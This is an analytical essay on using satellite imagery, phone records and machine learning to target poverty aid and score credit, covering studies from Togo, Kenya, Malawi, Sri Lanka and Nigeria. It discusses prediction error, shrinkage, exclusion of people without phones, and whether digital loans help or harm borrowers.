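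The likely reason is that towns are richer than villages on average and are easy to recognise from above. A model that could only tell them apart would get much of a national ranking right. Outside India and the United States, predictions of how urban a place was had a rank correlation only 0.07 to 0.26 lower than the wealth predictions did. The upper end of that range is not small, so the images carry some further information about wealth, but less than the national figures suggest. This is a problem for any programme confined to towns or to the countryside, such as Malawi's urban pandemic scheme.

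Even a national programme can divide its money wrongly between rural and urban areas. In eight of the ten countries, rural areas' share of the money in the simulated programmes was 1 to 5 percentage points smaller than it would have been using the survey data. Random error alone can cause this. If villages make up nearly all of the poorest fifth, random errors will mostly exclude villages, and some of the replacements will be towns.

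In the Philippines and the United States the error went the other way, and rural areas got 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth is less closely tied to urbanisation in these countries, so a model that predicts wealth from built-up land misses poor people in cities. To test whether inaccuracy alone could explain this bias, Aiken and colleagues added random noise to the true wealth figures until they were as inaccurate as the predictions. The noise favoured towns in both countries, so the bias against the urban poor came from the satellite predictions specifically.

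They also tried a simple remedy, setting separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas so that each got its proper share of places. This worked when they knew which areas were urban, but brought no improvement when they also had to infer that from the images.

### What an R² of 0.75 does to a cut-off

The 2026 Africa-wide model has an R² of 0.75, near the top of the range of 0.56 to 0.76 that Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues found in eight recent papers. An R² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the model's typical error is still half as large as the typical difference between a neighbourhood and the average.

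The team reported a range for each neighbourhood as well as a single estimate. They trained the model to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of wealth for places that look alike in the images. Then they used a method called conformal prediction, comparing these ranges with held-back survey results and widening every range by the same margin until 90% of them contained the true figure. The 90% rate holds on average across neighbourhoods, but not necessarily for any particular one.

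Half of the resulting ranges are more than 28.7 points wide on the 100-point index. A range of that width centred on the average neighbourhood runs from 18 to 47. Households at the bottom of this range have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the top have televisions and refrigerators. About 40% of the surveyed neighbourhoods fall within it.

Suppose an agency pays every neighbourhood with a score below 20. If it treats the model's single estimates as true, it will leave out 20% of the neighbourhoods that qualify and pay 13% of those that don't. These figures and the overall error rate of 15.7% imply that about 350 in every 1,000 neighbourhoods qualify. The agency's decisions would be 84% accurate by the usual measure, but for every 1,000 neighbourhoods it would miss about 70 that qualify and pay about 86 that don't.

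Improving the model would narrow the range only slowly. If the errors keep the same shape, the width of the range is proportional to the square root of 1 − R², so halving it would take an R² of about 0.94.

### Checking a map against a census

The accuracy figures for African maps all come from comparing predictions with surveys, and a survey's figure for one small area may be based on a couple of dozen households. In *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025) sought a firmer standard by treating a very large Mexican household survey from 2015 as a census, which gave them a "true" poverty rate for each municipality. They drew 500 samples from the survey, produced poverty maps from each sample by several methods, and compared the maps with the known rates.

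Maps built with machine learning and public geographic data did worse than maps built with the traditional methods, which combine a survey with census records. This was mainly because data gathered from above had limited predictive power. But when Corral and colleagues gave both approaches the same data, machine learning still produced more biased estimates, particularly for the poorest areas.

The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* explains why R², the usual check on a map's accuracy, can miss a constant error. As map-makers commonly calculate it, R² measures how closely two sets of figures move together, so adding or subtracting the same amount everywhere does not change it. If three districts have poverty rates of 20%, 40% and 60% and a map shows 10%, 30% and 50%, the R² is a perfect 1. An agency could still use the map to rank the districts, but if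 it allocated its budget in proportion to the number of poor people, it would underfund all three relative to districts with accurate estimates.

Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez judged machine learning more harshly over time. Their 2023 working paper, *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, concluded that the method could rival traditional maps when it had good data, which in their tests meant data drawn from the census. In both the working paper and the later version, public geographic data alone gave poor results, and that test is the closest to what most satellite map-makers do.

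In *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026) studied welfare predictions for unsurveyed parts of East Africa. The models overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single industry, and tended to underestimate it in richer, urban and more diverse economies. Predictions that shrink toward the mean would produce this pattern. Models that took account of geography were more accurate overall, but hardly better in the places where predictions had been worst.

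Measured accuracy also depends on how far the test areas are from the training areas. When Algama and colleagues tested their Sri Lankan model on units scattered at random among the training units, it found 87% of the poorest quarter, compared with the 25% that picking at random would find. Holding out whole divisional secretariats lowered this to 83%. When they held out an entire province, the result ranged from 94% in the Western Province, around the commercial capital, to 46% in the Northern Province, which the civil war had damaged. Agencies are most likely to need maps for places like the Northern Province.

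### The case for using maps anyway

A satellite poverty map has to improve on what an agency would otherwise use, which is often an old census or nothing. Corral and colleagues used census data from the same year as the survey for the traditional methods, which few poor countries could do. Newhouse, Merfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico*, found that combining satellite imagery with a household survey can improve on existing estimates when the census is old or poverty is changing quickly. These results are compatible because imagery may be better than an old census even though it is worse than a recent one.

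New surveys may also become rarer. The United States Agency for International Development paid for the Demographic and Health Surveys, and after the cuts to its funding, Pettersson and colleagues thought in 2025 that new rounds were unlikely. Maps would then be more useful, but map-makers would have fewer recent surveys to train and check them with.

### Measuring whether a programme worked

Researchers also use maps to evaluate programmes, by comparing predicted wealth in places with and without them. Shrinkage makes a programme's effect look too small. If k is the slope from regressing predictions on true values, a programme that raises wealth by τ raises the average prediction by only kτ. In the African models that Pettersson and colleagues tested in 2025, k averaged 0.79, so a true gain of 5 points on the wealth index would show up as about 4.

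Pettersson and colleagues remove this bias by dividing by the slope, k, which a team can calculate once from survey data it already holds. They also tested Tweedie's correction, which adjusts each prediction by an amount that depends on how closely other predictions cluster around it. In simulations, the uncorrected predictions captured about 54% of a change in the true effect, while both corrections came within 1% of the full amount.

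They then compared African districts that had World Bank or Chinese aid projects with districts that did not, once using surveyed wealth and once using predictions. Tweedie's correction reduced the average gap between the two sets of results from 0.69 to 0.57 index points, a much smaller improvement than in the simulations. Penalising bias during training instead raised k to 0.99 but lowered R² from about 0.75 to between 0.67 and 0.70, so a team that chose its map by R² would reject the less biased one.

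The correction assumes that the programme itself does not change the prediction errors. A ministry handing out metal roofs, as in the earlier example, would violate that assumption.

*Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) surveys papers in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 that measured outcomes remotely. Half of them trained a predictor on one set of places and then compared average predictions between treated and untreated places, without correcting for shrinkage. The paper also reanalyses an Indian experiment that paid farmers not to burn their fields, and estimates that this approach understated the scheme's effect by 47%, the kind of error that could lead a government to close a programme that works.

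### Surveying only the uncertain places

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues propose SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control), a way to choose recipients that uses the map only where it is decisive. An agency first decides what share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to miss. It also needs a small recent survey to show how large the map's errors are on each side of the eligibility line.

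The agency then drops the neighbourhoods that are almost certainly above the line. It uses the survey to set how certain it must be, so that the share of eligible neighbourhoods it drops stays within the limit. It pays the neighbourhoods clearly below the line without visiting them. Surveyors visit the rest, and the agency pays those that qualify. A separate setting determines how sure the agency must be before paying without a visit. SAFE tries every value of this setting and keeps the one that delivers the most money per eligible recipient.

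In an invented example of the trade-off, a country has 400 villages, of which 100 are eligible. Surveying a village costs $100, the budget is $40,000, and the agency will accept missing 5% of the eligible villages. The map rules out 200 villages, including five eligible ones. Of the other 200, 60 look clearly poor, and 54 of these are eligible. The remaining 140 are uncertain and include 41 eligible villages. The table compares several ways to spend the budget, each of which misses five eligible villages.

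| Approach | Villages surveyed | Villages paid | Payment per village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 5% at random, pay the rest | 0 | 380 | $105 |
| Drop 5% at random, survey the rest | 380 | 95 | $21 |
| Screen with the map, pay all that remain | 0 | 200 | $200 |
| Screen with the map, survey all that remain | 200 | 95 | $211 |
| Screen, pay the clear cases, survey the uncertain ones | 140 | 101 | $257 |

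SAFE would select the option in the last row, which pays six villages that don't qualify but saves $6,000 in survey costs compared with visiting all 200. An agency that already knew every village's status could pay $421 to each of the 95 that qualify.

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues ran simulations of this kind for 17 countries, each time with a model that had not been trained on that country. On average, SAFE delivered more per eligible recipient than any other workable approach, for every limit on exclusion from 0 to 30%. But they set the budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, as the example does, which makes surveys look very expensive. If the example's budget were $400,000, surveying 380 villages would leave $3,811 for each eligible one. SAFE would do best by surveying all 200 that remain after screening, which would leave $4,000, so the map would add only 5%.

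The limit on exclusion also depends on the calibration survey resembling the places where the agency uses the map. A survey from before a drought or a war may not match current conditions, and the team recommends a new one in each region. Even with a new survey, the 5% is a national average, and the missed villages could all belong to one district or one group of herders. The simulations also define eligibility by the asset index. An agency could keep exclusion below 5% by that measure and still miss areas like the eight in Sri Lanka that were among the poorest by consumption but not by assets.

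## Phone records and cash aid in Togo

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, a month after the country's first COVID-19 cases. Togo had no registry of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not collect data on wealth. But a voter register from late 2019 listed people's occupations, so the government began with informal workers around Lomé, the capital, where lockdown had stopped many people from working. About half a million people received roughly $20 a month for three months.

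The government then wanted to reach the rural poor. Working with academics and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, it chose recipients in two stages. It first used a satellite map to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units. It then identified the poorest phone subscribers in those cantons with a model of call detail records, which are phone operators' logs of who called or texted whom, when and from which tower. This rural version paid 138,589 people between November 2020 and August 2021. Women received $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months.

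The target changed along with the method. A minister had described Novissi as help for the most vulnerable people and those hit hardest by the lockdown measures. The rural model was designed to identify people with low living standards, who are not always those whose incomes have just fallen.

### From call logs to a poverty score

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe and evaluate the system, which they helped to build, in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. Their code turned each subscriber's logs into between 857 and 1,042 numbers, such as how many contacts the person had, how many towers their calls passed through, how often they phoned abroad or at night, and how much mobile data and mobile money they used.

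To train the model, the team also needed examples of people whose living standards were known. In September 2020, Togo's statistics institute phoned subscribers who seemed to live in the eligible cantons and obtained 8,915 usable interviews. Recording consumption by phone wasn't feasible, so the team asked about possessions and family and calculated a proxy means test score from the answers, using weights from a 2018–19 national survey. The team then trained the model, which combined many small decision trees, to predict this score from the phone data.

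The phone score was therefore a proxy for the proxy means test, which was itself a proxy for consumption. The proxy means test explained 48% of the variation in consumption across the country, but a version fitted only to rural households explained 17% of the variation among them. The phone predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.17. Most of that correlation came from geography, since the features that recorded where people made their calls reached 0.35 on their own.

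The budget covered 29% of the people who registered in the eligible cantons, so the programme set the cut-off at the 29th percentile of predictions, or about $1.25 a day. Shrinkage of the predictions toward the mean therefore could not leave money unspent.

These models go out of date quickly. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10 to 14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing people by area. *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data* (Blumenstock, 2018), which used a 2015 survey from Afghanistan, also found that a model trained in one country could not estimate people's characteristics in another.

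### Phone scores against the alternatives

To compare methods, Aiken and colleagues simulated paying 29% of the people in a survey and counted how many of the poorest 29% each method missed. They did this for the rural programme and for a hypothetical national one.

| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
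| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test with a full registry | not tested | 37% |

Each method selects as many people as there are poor people, so the share of those paid who are not poor (the inclusion error) equals the share of poor people who are left out (the exclusion error).

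For the rural programme, the phone model did better than any other method the government could have used. It reached eight more of every 100 poor subscribers than choosing whole prefectures would have, but it still missed more than half of the poor subscribers. In the national simulation, a rule that put farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model.

A full registry would have done better still, but Togo didn't have one and could not have built one during the pandemic. The 37% is also a best case, because the team fitted and tested the formula on the same survey. A formula in real use loses accuracy as its survey ages, which was one of IDinsight's complaints about Kenya's formula.

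The phone model classified 69% of rural subscribers correctly. Only 29% counted as poor, so a programme that paid nobody would have classified 71% correctly, and the exclusion figures are much more informative than this accuracy rate.

A weakness of the rural figures is that they define "poor" by the proxy means test. The test's formula includes a household's prefecture, which probably makes any method that uses location, including the phone model, look more accurate than it is. Aiken and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by replacing consumption with the proxy means test as the measure of poverty in the national simulation. Every method looked more accurate, but the phone model gained no substantial advantage over the others.

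The researchers also estimated how the money would affect overall welfare, giving more weight to gains for poorer people. Splitting $4 million equally among all 154,238 registrants would give each about $26. Every targeting method they simulated could increase welfare more than that, given the right number of recipients and payment size. Novissi is therefore a partly favourable case, since the phone model was a clear improvement on the choices available in 2020 to a government that had to act within months.

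### People without a usable score

These error rates cover only phone users. People without access to a phone could not take part in the programme, because registration and payment both required one. In the 2018–19 survey, 65% of adults had a phone, but in rural areas the figure was 71% for men and only 33% for women. Among phone users, the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. A fairness check limited to phone users cannot detect the larger gap between men and women in phone access, which arose before the model scored anyone.

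The missing people were also poorer. Households that gave the surveyors a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for those that did not. An earlier study in Afghanistan found the same pattern.

Recipients also needed a voter card and a SIM card used in the previous months, and had to complete a registration menu on the phone, which took four attempts on average. Of every 100 voters in the eligible cantons, about 40 tried to register and 29 succeeded. About 27% of registrations matched no phone records, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or rarely used their old ones, which left about 21 of the 100 voters with a score. If poor voters got through these steps at the same rate as everyone else and the model then identified 47% of them, about 10 in every 100 poor voters would have received cash, compared with only 21 under a perfect model.

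Phone sharing, which is common in Togo, causes a subtler problem because each score is based on the records of a SIM card. The programme allowed several people to register on one handset if each had a SIM and a voter card, but someone who only occasionally borrows a handset leaves few records to score. If two people share a SIM, their records merge. For example, if a widow used the number of her son, who trades cattle across the region, his calls and travel would affect whether she was classed as poor. Only one of them could register the SIM. When interviewers later phoned registered numbers and asked for the registered person by name, 17% of the interviews were with someone who did not say they were that person.

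### What surveys found and phone records missed

The same researchers also ran a randomised trial of the rural programme, first reported in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023). It covered 49,083 people who had registered and met the criteria. A randomly chosen 27,673 received monthly payments straight away. The other 21,410 got the same total from June 2021 and were not told about it beforehand.

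In May 2021, before the second group received anything, interviewers called 24,294 of these people and obtained 9,511 usable interviews. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, along with estimates that use only phone data. To make these estimates, the team trained models to predict each outcome from phone use, ran them on the records of 48,759 people, and compared the predictions for the two groups.

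| Outcome | Effect in the survey | Phone model trained before the payments | Phone model trained after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| Mental health | 0.072 | not available | 0.028 |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| All seven welfare measures combined | 0.061 | not available | 0.015 |

The gains were small, as expected from payments of about $14 a month. An effect of 0.064 would move a person from the 50th percentile of food security to about the 53rd. The results for food security and mental health are statistically significant, while the result for perceived status is weaker (p = 0.074). The phone estimates were mostly indistinguishable from zero. The model trained after the payments did show borderline gains in mental health (p = 0.053) and in access to health care, where the survey had found no clear effect.

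*Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact*, a summary by the randomised-trial research network J-PAL, also lists financial inclusion as a gain. In the 2023 results, that effect was 0.007, well within the range of chance.

The cash had no detectable effect on the proxy means test either. The formula counts possessions and family traits that a few small payments would hardly change. An agency that judged Novissi by the test score it had used to choose recipients would therefore have concluded that the money did nothing, however well the phone model predicted that score. This is a proxy failure because the surveys showed that the money helped.

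### Why a model can see levels and miss changes

A model can predict who is poor from any lasting difference between people. For example, someone who makes all their calls from a remote canton and never uses mobile data is probably poorer than someone who calls from a market town and uses mobile data. But receiving $14 a month doesn't make people move to a market town, and the model can detect the effect of the cash only if the cash changes the features it relies on.

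Location was the model's best predictor of poverty, but it was much less useful for predicting hunger or distress. Aiken and colleagues found that the ratio of variation between cantons to variation within them was between 8 and 15 for the proxy means test, but only between 1.3 and 2.1 for food security and the other welfare measures. Everyone in the trial also lived in a poor canton and was predicted to be poor, so the model had few lasting differences between people to learn from. In the survey after the payments, phone data explained 4.9% of the variation in the proxy means test and 0.8% of the variation in food security.

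Under the shrinkage formula, with an R² of 0.008, a true gain of 0.064 would appear in the predictions as a gain of about 0.0005, even if the cash changed people's phone use in exactly the way that phone use differs between better-fed and worse-fed people. Dividing the estimate by the slope corrects for shrinkage reasonably well in satellite maps, where the slope was about 0.79. Here the slope would be 0.008, so the correction would multiply both the estimate and its random error by 125.

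Noisy survey answers are probably not the main explanation. The team knew for certain who had received the cash, and used a model to predict this from phone records. It scored between 0.515 and 0.522, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Adding mobile money records raised the score to 0.998, but only because those records show the payments arriving. A model that used mobile money as a sign of wealth would have made the programme look successful whether or not anyone ate better. This would be causal Goodhart, like the metal roofs in the earlier example. The team left mobile money out of its main analysis.

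The effects of larger payments might be easier to detect. Aiken and colleagues cite a Kenyan study of one-time $1,000 transfers, in which estimates from satellite images of housing resembled the survey results but were noisier. They also cite preliminary work on a cash programme in Haiti, where phone-based estimates of food security were again too noisy to show an effect.

The published version, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces*, adds a more encouraging result. When the team used survey outcomes from after the payments together with the phone predictions, the estimates were similar to those from surveys alone. Simple arithmetic shows how a combination like this can work. Each person's outcome equals the prediction plus an error, so

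effect on outcomes = effect on predictions + effect on errors.

The agency can calculate the first term for everyone from phone records and estimate the second from interviews with a sample from both groups. But with an R² as low as those in the 2023 version, nearly all of the effect is in the second term. The agency would still need the interviews, and the phone data could not reduce their number by much.

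### Are the poorest the right people to pay?

Novissi's model looked for the people with the least. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, ask whether a programme should look for the people who would gain the most. They use an earlier trial in Siaya County, western Kenya, where GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. (Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and sat on its board.)

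Haushofer and colleagues' 2022 working paper studies 4,749 households with thatched roofs, in villages that received the money and villages that did not. The team used 16 traits of the kind found in a proxy means test to predict what each household would consume per person without the money, and how much the money would add to the household's total consumption. Nobody can observe the same household with and without a transfer, so the model estimated gains by comparing similar households in the two sets of villages. The team made the predictions for each fifth of the sample with a model trained on the other four fifths, so that no model was tested on households used to train it.

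Without transfers, the half of households predicted to be poorest consumed 45% less per person than the half predicted to gain most. But transfers raised consumption 64% more in the half predicted to gain most. Household size was the strongest predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households were less poor per person to begin with and gained more from the same sum, perhaps because they could spare someone to try a new line of work. Households headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain most, while the poorest more often had young or elderly heads.

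Which half to pay depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer household. In an invented example, a programme can afford one transfer and must choose among three households of equal size. An elderly couple consumes $400 per person a year and would gain $100 per person. A farming family consumes $600 and would gain $180, and a shopkeeper's family consumes $1,000 and would gain $250. The last three columns show the value of each gain under different weights, scaled so that a dollar for the shopkeeper's family always counts as one.

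| Household | Gain per person | Every dollar counts equally | A dollar counts double at half the consumption | A dollar counts four times at half the consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly couple | $100 | 100 | 250 | 625 |
| Farming family | $180 | 180 | 300 | 500 |
| Shopkeeper's family | $250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The transfer goes to the shopkeeper under equal weights, to the farmers under the middle rule, and to the elderly couple under the steepest rule. More data on the three households would not determine which column to use.

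Haushofer and colleagues varied the weight through a parameter, α, in a formula where the value of an extra dollar falls exponentially as consumption rises. At α = 0, all dollars count equally. When the outcome was consumption, paying only the poorest half beat paying only the households that would gain most once α passed about 0.012, which they regard as a very strong preference for the poor. Even at 0.015, a planner free to pick any households would choose 64% of recipients from outside the poorest half. In the 2025 article, they still conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

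The group averages make the choice look much closer than that. Choosing the poorest half is better if a dollar gained there counts for more than 1.64 times as much as a dollar gained in the other half. Under the middle rule in the table, a dollar gained in the poorest half would count for about 1.8 times as much. This suggests that the team's result depends heavily on its predictions for individual households. It doesn't overturn the result, because the team calculated household by household and averages hide a lot of variation between households.

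Those predictions are uncertain. The gap in gains between the two halves was 51% of the average effect, but the team's preferred 95% interval runs from 86% in favour of the biggest gainers to 10% in favour of the poorest. The gaps for assets and income were smaller and could easily be due to chance. Gains are also hard to predict with the tools most agencies have. When the team repeated the analysis with an ordinary regression, the kind used for Kenya's insurance premiums, the households selected gained less than half of what the regression had predicted. An agency can learn to predict gains only from a trial of a similar programme, and Togo had no such trial in 2020.

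There are also moral reasons to start with the poorest. Households headed by widows, and those with few working-age adults, gained less from the money. Haushofer and colleagues warn that paying whoever gains most could deepen existing inequalities, and that these households may need larger or longer support to benefit as much as others. The surveys followed people for less than three years, and consumption, assets and income do not capture all the effects of money on the poorest people. The poorest half gained as much as the other half on the study's index of food security.

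The purpose of the money also matters, since a $1,000 grant can start a business, whereas Novissi paid for food during a lockdown. The Togo trial found little sign that gains differed by poverty, gender or occupation, although everyone in it was predicted to be poor. If people do gain equally, an agency can pay the poorest first without reducing the total benefit.

It must still decide how much to pay each person. Novissi paid all selected women the same amount and all selected men slightly less, regardless of how far below the cut-off their scores fell. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) notes that paying everyone below a predicted-consumption cut-off does not necessarily minimise any particular measure of remaining hardship.

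## Credit scores from mobile phone data

Togo's government used phone records to find very poor people. Lenders, whose customers often have no collateral or credit history, use similar records to find people who will repay loans. In Kenya, 32% of adults borrow from mobile-money providers, according to World Bank survey data cited in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026).

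These lenders train their models to predict repayment. That makes sense for a business that wants its money back, but repayment doesn't measure whether the borrower ends up better or worse off.

### From phone use to a score

In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2019) worked with a South American phone company that was moving customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which in effect gave each customer about $30 of credit a month. Of the 7,068 customers who switched, 11% defaulted, defined as falling more than 15 days behind. The company had selected them loosely to learn about the risks, which helped the research because a lender normally sees repayment only among people it has already judged safe.

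The researchers turned each customer's earlier calls and texts into about 5,500 numbers. Most of these describe how people manage their phone spending, such as whether it is erratic, is growing, or follows a monthly cycle, which may indicate a salary. A model then learned which patterns were associated with default. The researchers compared customers only with others from the same period, so that the model would not attribute the effects of a bad month to individual borrowers.

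The AUC measures a model's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Among customers with thin credit files, the phone models had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.76, while models based on credit-bureau records had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57. The phone models did about as well for customers with no bureau record at all.

Many lending apps now read text messages too. In Kenya, people get a text after every mobile-money transaction, so an app with permission to read their messages can reconstruct an account statement, including wages, bills and bets. Mwesigwa and colleagues spent nine months in 2025 among startups and banks in Nairobi that build credit scores from phone data. The teams could compute hundreds of features but usually kept fewer than 20, and a data scientist at a large bank said the bank normally used logistic regression,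 a simple, old method.

One startup built its first model on the assumption that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would repay their loans, but only about 20% did. A team member said these customers didn't much mind small penalties and repaid when they felt like it.

### From a score to a cut-off

Suppose a lender charges a fee f, as a share of the loan, and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. If q is the probability of repayment, the expected profit per dollar lent is

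q × f − (1 − q).

The lender can expect a profit when the borrower's chance of repaying, q, is above 1/(1 + f), where f is the fee as a share of the loan. With a fee of 15%, the lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 87%. The formula leaves out running costs, money recovered after a default, and future business. If a customer who repays will bring in further profit worth 25% of the first loan, the cut-off falls to 1/1.40, or 71%. This helps to explain why a Kenyan bank lends to new mass-market borrowers even though, as one of its managers told Mwesigwa and colleagues, 20 to 30% of them default. The bank earns its money from those who repay and borrow again.

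The same manager was frustrated that scorecards with a Gini coefficient of 0.80 to 0.85 (twice the AUC, minus one) still led to default rates of 15 to 30%. Mwesigwa and colleagues infer that the true Gini must have been much lower. That may be so, but the Gini measures only how well a model ranks people, and the default rate also depends on where the lender sets the cut-off and how risky the applicants are.

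In a hypothetical example that ignores future loans, three people apply for a $10 loan with a 15% fee. A seamstress would buy cloth and end up $4 better off after repaying. A taxi driver would spend the money on football bets and end up, on average, $3 worse off. Each has a 90% chance of repaying, so the lender expects to make 35 cents on each loan (0.9 × $1.50 − 0.1 × $10) and approves both. The third applicant is a mother who needs medicine for her child. The loan is worth $6 to her, but her chance of repaying is 85%, so the lender expects to lose 22.5 cents and refuses.

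All of these decisions are correct by the lender's own standard, and predicting repayment more accurately would not change any of them. Critics of digital lending mostly worry about people like the driver, but the best studies are mainly about people like the mother.

### Testing the claim that the loans do harm

Digital loans may well harm borrowers, because annual interest rates typically run from 138% to over 1,000% and many borrowers do not know the terms.

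*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with a Nigerian lending app that charges 15 to 22% a month. The trial covered 46,937 new applicants, and the lender approved half of them regardless of their score. About three months later, the researchers interviewed 1,618 applicants by phone. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users*, 984 were from the automatic-approval group and 634 were from the group under the usual score.

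Among people the score would have rejected, automatic approval raised borrowing by about $30. It also raised subjective well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain came from less depression. The team detected no effect on income and spending, resilience to shocks or women's economic empowerment, and could rule out large changes in either direction. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), again reports that approval raised well-being and that larger loans had no effect on it.

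The gain in well-being is surprisingly large, about four times the mental-health gain from Togo's cash payments, which recipients did not have to repay. The analysis includes only 3.4% of the people in the trial, and those who agreed to talk may differ from the rest. Three months is also too short to see much of what follows a default, and 23% of the borrowers in the sample defaulted at least once.

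*Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) studied a lender in Kenya that tests whether its model is too strict by randomly approving some applicants the model would reject. The study compared 5,023 of these borrowers with 4,352 similar applicants who were rejected. The borrowers reported 20.8% higher monthly income than the rejected applicants and were 23.5% more likely to have work. Data from their phones also showed larger transactions, trips to 9.4% more cities and 26.8% more text messages.

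I would put less weight on these results than their size suggests. The lender supplied the data and collected most of it when people applied for loans, so Chen and colleagues could measure changes only in people who applied again. People whom a loan had pushed into default would probably be less likely to reapply. The income figures come from loan applications, where people have a reason to exaggerate. The team also checked data that the app collects in the background until the user deletes it, and found similar results for transactions and travel. But a loan can itself generate text messages and transactions, and one of the well-being measures is the share of a person's contacts who repaid this same lender on time. In Togo, phone models had missed gains that a survey picked up, so such measures can err in either direction.

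Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2021), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, studied Kutchova, a loan of a few dollars offered in Malawi through the phone company Airtel. They compared people just above the credit score cut-off with people just below it, who should be alike in other respects. Those just above were 12 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with their finances, from a base of 55%, and they found no significant harm on other measures. But people at the cut-off borrowed only about $2 on average over nine months, which is too little to do much good or damage.

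Borrowers repaid 38% of Kutchova loans in full and on time, repaid 47% in full but late, and never fully repaid the other 15%. The published terms gave a late fee of 2.5%, but the real fee was 12.5%, with another 10% after a further 15 days. The researchers discovered this only when they received the lender's records.

If all the loans were the same size, then for every $100 lent, customers who paid on time would bring in $3.80 in fees, late payers would bring in more than $10, and loans on which borrowers paid nothing would cost the lender $11. Brailovskaya and colleagues calculate that the lender would have lost money if it had charged the late fee it advertised. For a lender like this, the most profitable customers are those who pay late but eventually pay. A score trained on profit would rank such people highly, although there is no sign that Kutchova's score was trained this way.

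After a 15-minute phone lesson on the fees and risks of Kutchova loans, the share of people who took one out rose by 4 percentage points from 25%. Many said they had learned that a loan repaid on time was cheaper than they had thought.

In *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies*, Robinson, Park and Blumenstock (2022) reviewed eight studies, three of which measured welfare rigorously. None found statistically significant harm, and the gains were mostly modest. One of the three examined M-Shwari, a large Kenyan loan product. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarises that study's main result as a fall of about 6 percentage points in the chance of forgoing essential expenses after a loss of income. The reviewers warn that lenders who work with researchers may be more trustworthy than the rest of the market, where fraudulent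 apps are common.

The evidence does not support the claim that these loans harm the typical borrower near the cut-off. It suggests that some of the people whom lenders refuse would have benefited, and repayment may be a poor proxy for welfare as much because of these refusals as because of loans to people who end up worse off. This evidence covers only applicants near or below the cut-off. Measuring how loans affect safer customers, who make up most of a lender's business, would require refusing some of them at random, which none of these studies did.

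Lending to everyone who might gain is also expensive. Kenya's government launched the Hustler Fund in November 2022 to reach people whom commercial lenders turned away. An engineer at a phone company told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the fund's designers disregarded common warning signs such as gambling. A civil rights group later reported default rates as high as 68.3%. Looser scoring may not fully explain the defaults, because the president had announced that the fund would not report defaulters to credit bureaus. Default rates also do not show whether the borrowers gained.

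### Late fees, credit bureaus and the rules in Kenya

M-Shwari charges 7.5% for a 30-day loan and another 7.5% for a 30-day extension, according to Robinson and colleagues. If the borrower has not repaid after 120 days, the lender reports the default to a credit bureau. By 2020 the bureaus held negative listings for more than 2.6 million Kenyans, about 15% of whom owed less than $2. A senior official, Susan Auma Mang'eni, said in 2025 that a listing lasts seven years. Phone companies resell unused numbers, so a person who buys a SIM card can inherit the previous owner's default.

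A listing then affects later scores. At one large bank, the bureau's data made up 85% of the final score. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* reports that many borrowers default because of a temporary shock. It also describes a trial that offered people with long-overdue loans a payment plan or a way to become eligible again. A scoring model may still treat someone who missed a $2 payment during an illness as a risk after they recover.

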